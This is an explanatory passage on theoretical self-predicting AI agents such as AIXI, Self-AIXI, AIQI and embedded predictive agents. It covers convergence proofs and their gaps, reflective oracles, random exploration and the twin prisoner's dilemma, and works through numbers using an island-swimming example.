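A longer swim needs more planning. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of giving up and sinking at each stroke it doesn't plan. If it plans only the jump, it gives itself about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of reaching the other island. With two strokes unplanned, the chance is about 90 per cent, just below the threshold, so it has to plan the jump and at least nine strokes. But if the agent controlled a robot in the radioactive room, planning ten actions would mean assuming that radiation would corrupt none of them.

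### Distrust that is never tested

Planners can also hold false beliefs that they never test. AIXI would stay on the island if it thought there was more than a one in eleven chance of a fatal shark attack, and it would then never learn that there were no sharks. Meulemans and colleagues describe the general problem, which game theorists and AIXI researchers had already studied. If an agent is certain that any departure from its usual behaviour would be disastrous, its best response is to continue that behaviour, and it will never observe anything that contradicts its belief.

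Self-prediction adds another way for an agent to get stuck. AIXI stays ashore only if it has false beliefs about the water, but Self-AIXI can know everything about the water and still stay ashore because it mispredicts its own actions. Wyeth finds the second failure more jarring, since a designer could have made the agent trust itself by having it plan ahead.

The robot's distrust is better founded because it has misbehaved in the room. But once it stops going in, it stops testing that distrust too. If engineers shield the room next month, the robot won't find out unless someone tells it or it has another reason to go in. The professor is in the same position if he declines every invitation after a bad year. His record will still show eight failures in ten even if he has since become reliable.

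### The 2023 proof and its gaps

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. In their main theorem, the difference between the best value available and the value Self-AIXI achieves shrinks to zero on average, given its beliefs about the environment. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The true environment is one of those the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy is one of those its self-model considers.
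- The agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would follow actions it doesn't normally take.

Wyeth objects most strongly to the last assumption, which he says essentially assumes the conclusion. It limits the agent's shortfall, which is how much less the agent expects from its own later behaviour than the best policy would achieve. The average shortfall after the action that makes it largest must be less than 1/γ times the average after the actions the agent actually takes. If γ is 0.9, that is about 1.11 times, so the first can be only slightly larger than the second.

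The agent on the island fails this test. Ignoring delays, its shortfall ashore is 10, because it expects 0 and could have 10. With p at 0.8, it would expect −12 after jumping, a shortfall of 22. This is 2.2 times the shortfall ashore, so the theorem doesn't apply. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases, but an agent that has never tried swimming is not an exotic case.

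"Self-Predictive Universal AI" acknowledges as a limitation that Self-AIXI's self-model, ζ, needs a set of policies that already includes the one the agent ends up with. The agent's policy depends on ζ, which is an average over the policies in that set. If the agent's own policy is missing, adding it changes ζ and therefore how the agent chooses, so the added policy may no longer be its own.

### Using an oracle to include the agent in its own model

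Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) construct such a set in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that programs can query about whether a given program will produce a given output with more than a certain probability. That program may also query the oracle.

That would normally lead to contradictions. Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether its own probability of pressing a button is above 50 per cent, then does the opposite of the answer, much like Bob the rebel. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program presses the button half the time, so the true probability is exactly 50 per cent.

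Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the self-model covers every policy that a program with access to the oracle could follow, it includes a version of Self-AIXI, though that version may have to choose at random between equally good actions. The result holds for environments whose probabilities a computer can estimate as precisely as required, and for environments that also use the oracle. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled.

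These results fill the gap about the self-model but not the one about untried actions. Wyeth and colleagues say that they don't address the "off-policy" condition, and that nobody has shown it to hold for any set of policies and environments.

They also correct an equation in the 2023 paper. As printed, it doesn't update the self-model on the action the agent is considering. The difference can decide whether the agent jumps. Suppose it gives these weights to four policies:

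| Policy | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stays, but would swim if it were in the water | 0.50 |
| Stays, but would sink if it were in the water | 0.30 |
| Jumps and swims | 0.19 |
| Jumps and sinks | 0.01 |

The printed equation uses the overall chance of swimming, 0.69, and gives jumping an expected value of 6.9 − 31 = −24.1. The corrected equation uses the chance of swimming given that the agent jumps, which is 0.19/0.20 = 0.95. Jumping is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the agent jumps. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the printed equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, while the corrected one makes it an evidential decision theorist about its own later behaviour.

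### Wyeth's self-trust theorem

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed a clearer condition to replace the disputed one. His self-reflective AIXI predicts both its actions and its observations with a single model that uses a reflective oracle. He assumed that the environment is deterministic and that the agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the combination of that environment and the way the agent actually chooses actions. His theorem was that for any margin of error ε, if δ is small enough, the agent's results will be within ε of the best possible. To extend this to all later times, he also assumed that each turn has exactly one best action and that the agent discounts the future exponentially.

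The agent would only need to believe that it will probably keep choosing by the same rule, not that its choices are good. It could still learn that radiation sometimes interferes.

Wyeth later added a notice that the theorem is broken. His proof replaces the agent's predicted value for each later turn with the value of the best action available then. But the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes, so the replacement is invalid. He thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

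Sink or swim shows how such an underestimate can sustain itself. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it always follows its rule, and assigns the remaining 0.1 per cent to having a fault that would make it jump in and sink. If the rule recommends staying, the agent would jump only if it had the fault. It therefore expects to drown if it jumps, so jumping has an expected value of −100 and the rule does recommend staying.

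Suppose instead that the rule recommends jumping. The agent then gives itself a 99.9 per cent chance of swimming, so jumping is worth about 9.9 and the rule does recommend it. Both outcomes are consistent with the agent being almost certain that it follows its rule. Each prediction is self-fulfilling, like the hopeful and gloomy forecasts in Ainslie's account of willpower. To cross, the agent also needs reasonable expectations about what it would do after an action it doesn't expect to take.

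### Random exploration

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs the convergence result by adding random exploration, one of the remedies for the five-and-ten problem. With probability τ, Self-AIXI picks a random action instead of the one that looks best.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the agent has two actions on each turn. It then jumps by chance about once in 200 turns, and once in the water it swims with probability 0.995. Suppose also that it can return to the island and cross again, and that its initial estimate of 0.8 for swimming counts as 8 successes in 10 tries. It then needs 13 accidental crossings to raise that estimate above 0.909. These take about 2,600 turns ashore, and the agent has about a 6 per cent chance of drowning before it completes them.

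Kim and Lee first argue that because the agent sometimes tries each action, its predictions about what follows any short series of actions eventually become accurate, so it can recognise an action that would improve on its current behaviour. They then show that its total shortfall can't be much larger than the sum of the improvements still available from changing single actions on future turns, with later turns discounted.

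They still assume that the agent considers the true environment and its own policy, which a reflective oracle can arrange, but they no longer need the "off-policy" condition. The agent's results eventually come within a margin ε of the best possible. This margin depends on τ and never disappears, because the agent never stops exploring. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reasoning gives an eventual shortfall of at most about 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 if γ is 0.9 and τ is 0.01. With the same γ, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.05 or less would require a τ of at most 0.0025.

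Less exploration also slows learning. With two actions and τ at 0.01, any particular series of three random actions has a probability of 0.005³, or about one in 8 million. The proof guarantees that the agent will eventually succeed, but not how soon.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem compares the agent with the best it could still do from its present position. A drowned agent can't do any better, so by this measure it has no shortfall. Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting the strictest standards of this kind are certain to die eventually. If one of its two actions is always fatal, an agent that explores at this rate has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 turns. The agent on the island distrusts itself because a mistake would be fatal, so random exploration is a poor remedy.

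Kim and Lee's main proposal is an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It records how well things went after each action, uses the record to predict how well each available action would turn out, and usually takes the one with the best prediction. They prove that it too comes within a chosen margin of the best results, again provided that it sometimes explores at random and that the right predictor is among those it considers.

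AIQI can fail if the record comes from another agent's behaviour, because it then learns which actions went well when followed by that agent's later actions. If that agent often jumped into the water and sank, AIQI might stay ashore, even though it would have swum.

### Treating one's own action as evidence about others

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning in a framework they call embedded universal predictive intelligence. Their agents consider possible "universes", each describing how the agent and everything else behave. Both actions and observations can change how much weight an agent gives each universe.

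This affects how the agent treats similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the agent isn't quite sure that the other player is a copy, and gives these weights to four universes:

| What happens | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 |
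| Both defect | 0.45 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 |
| Only the agent defects | 0.05 |

If the agent cooperates, it rules out the universes in which it defects. The chance that the other player cooperates is then 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the agent defects, the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.1, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent should cooperate.

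Now suppose Self-AIXI starts with the same probabilities for each player separately. It expects to cooperate with probability 50 per cent, and it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 50 per cent whatever Self-AIXI does. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so it defects. Both agents can treat a present action as evidence about their own later actions, but with these beliefs only the embedded agent also treats it as evidence about the other player.

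One player's move doesn't have to cause the other's in any universe in the table. The embedded agent reasons like the evidential decision theorist who counts tonight's glass of wine as evidence about later dinners, and a causal theorist would make the same objection. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effects of an intervention.

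They argue that there are good reasons to give matching behaviour extra weight. Agents may resemble each other because they share an origin, like two copies of one AI model, or because they have found the same solution to a problem. A universe in which two agents run the same program also has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs, so an agent that favours simple explanations gives it more weight. These arguments support expecting some similarity, but not the figure of 0.9. With these payoffs, if the other agent is equally likely to match either move, the agent should cooperate only if the probability of a match is above 0.75.

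The same kind of learning could help the robot. Suppose 20 per cent of rooms are radioactive, and the robot slips on 30 per cent of its actions in those rooms and 1 per cent elsewhere. After one slip, the probability that the room is radioactive rises from 20 to about 88 per cent, because 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008) ≈ 0.88. An embedded agent can infer this from its own slip without a radiation detector, whereas Self-AIXI would have to wait for an observation.

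An embedded agent's predictions about what actually happens become accurate if it gives some weight to the true universe, including itself. Meulemans and colleagues show how to arrange this with reflective oracles or with a predictor they designed, whose hypotheses can include programs that use the same predictor. The agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong, so an embedded agent that plans only its next action can get stuck on the island. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come to plan as well as one that looks ahead indefinitely, but only under additional assumptions.

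Wyeth thinks the choice between joint and separate models matters less than it seems. He argues that with a reflective oracle, each kind of model gives some weight to the other, so Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and an embedded agent can learn that it isn't. Self-AIXI could therefore learn over many games against its copy that the copy's move always matches its own, though it would treat the match as an effect of its action. In a single game it has no time to learn this, so its initial beliefs matter much more.
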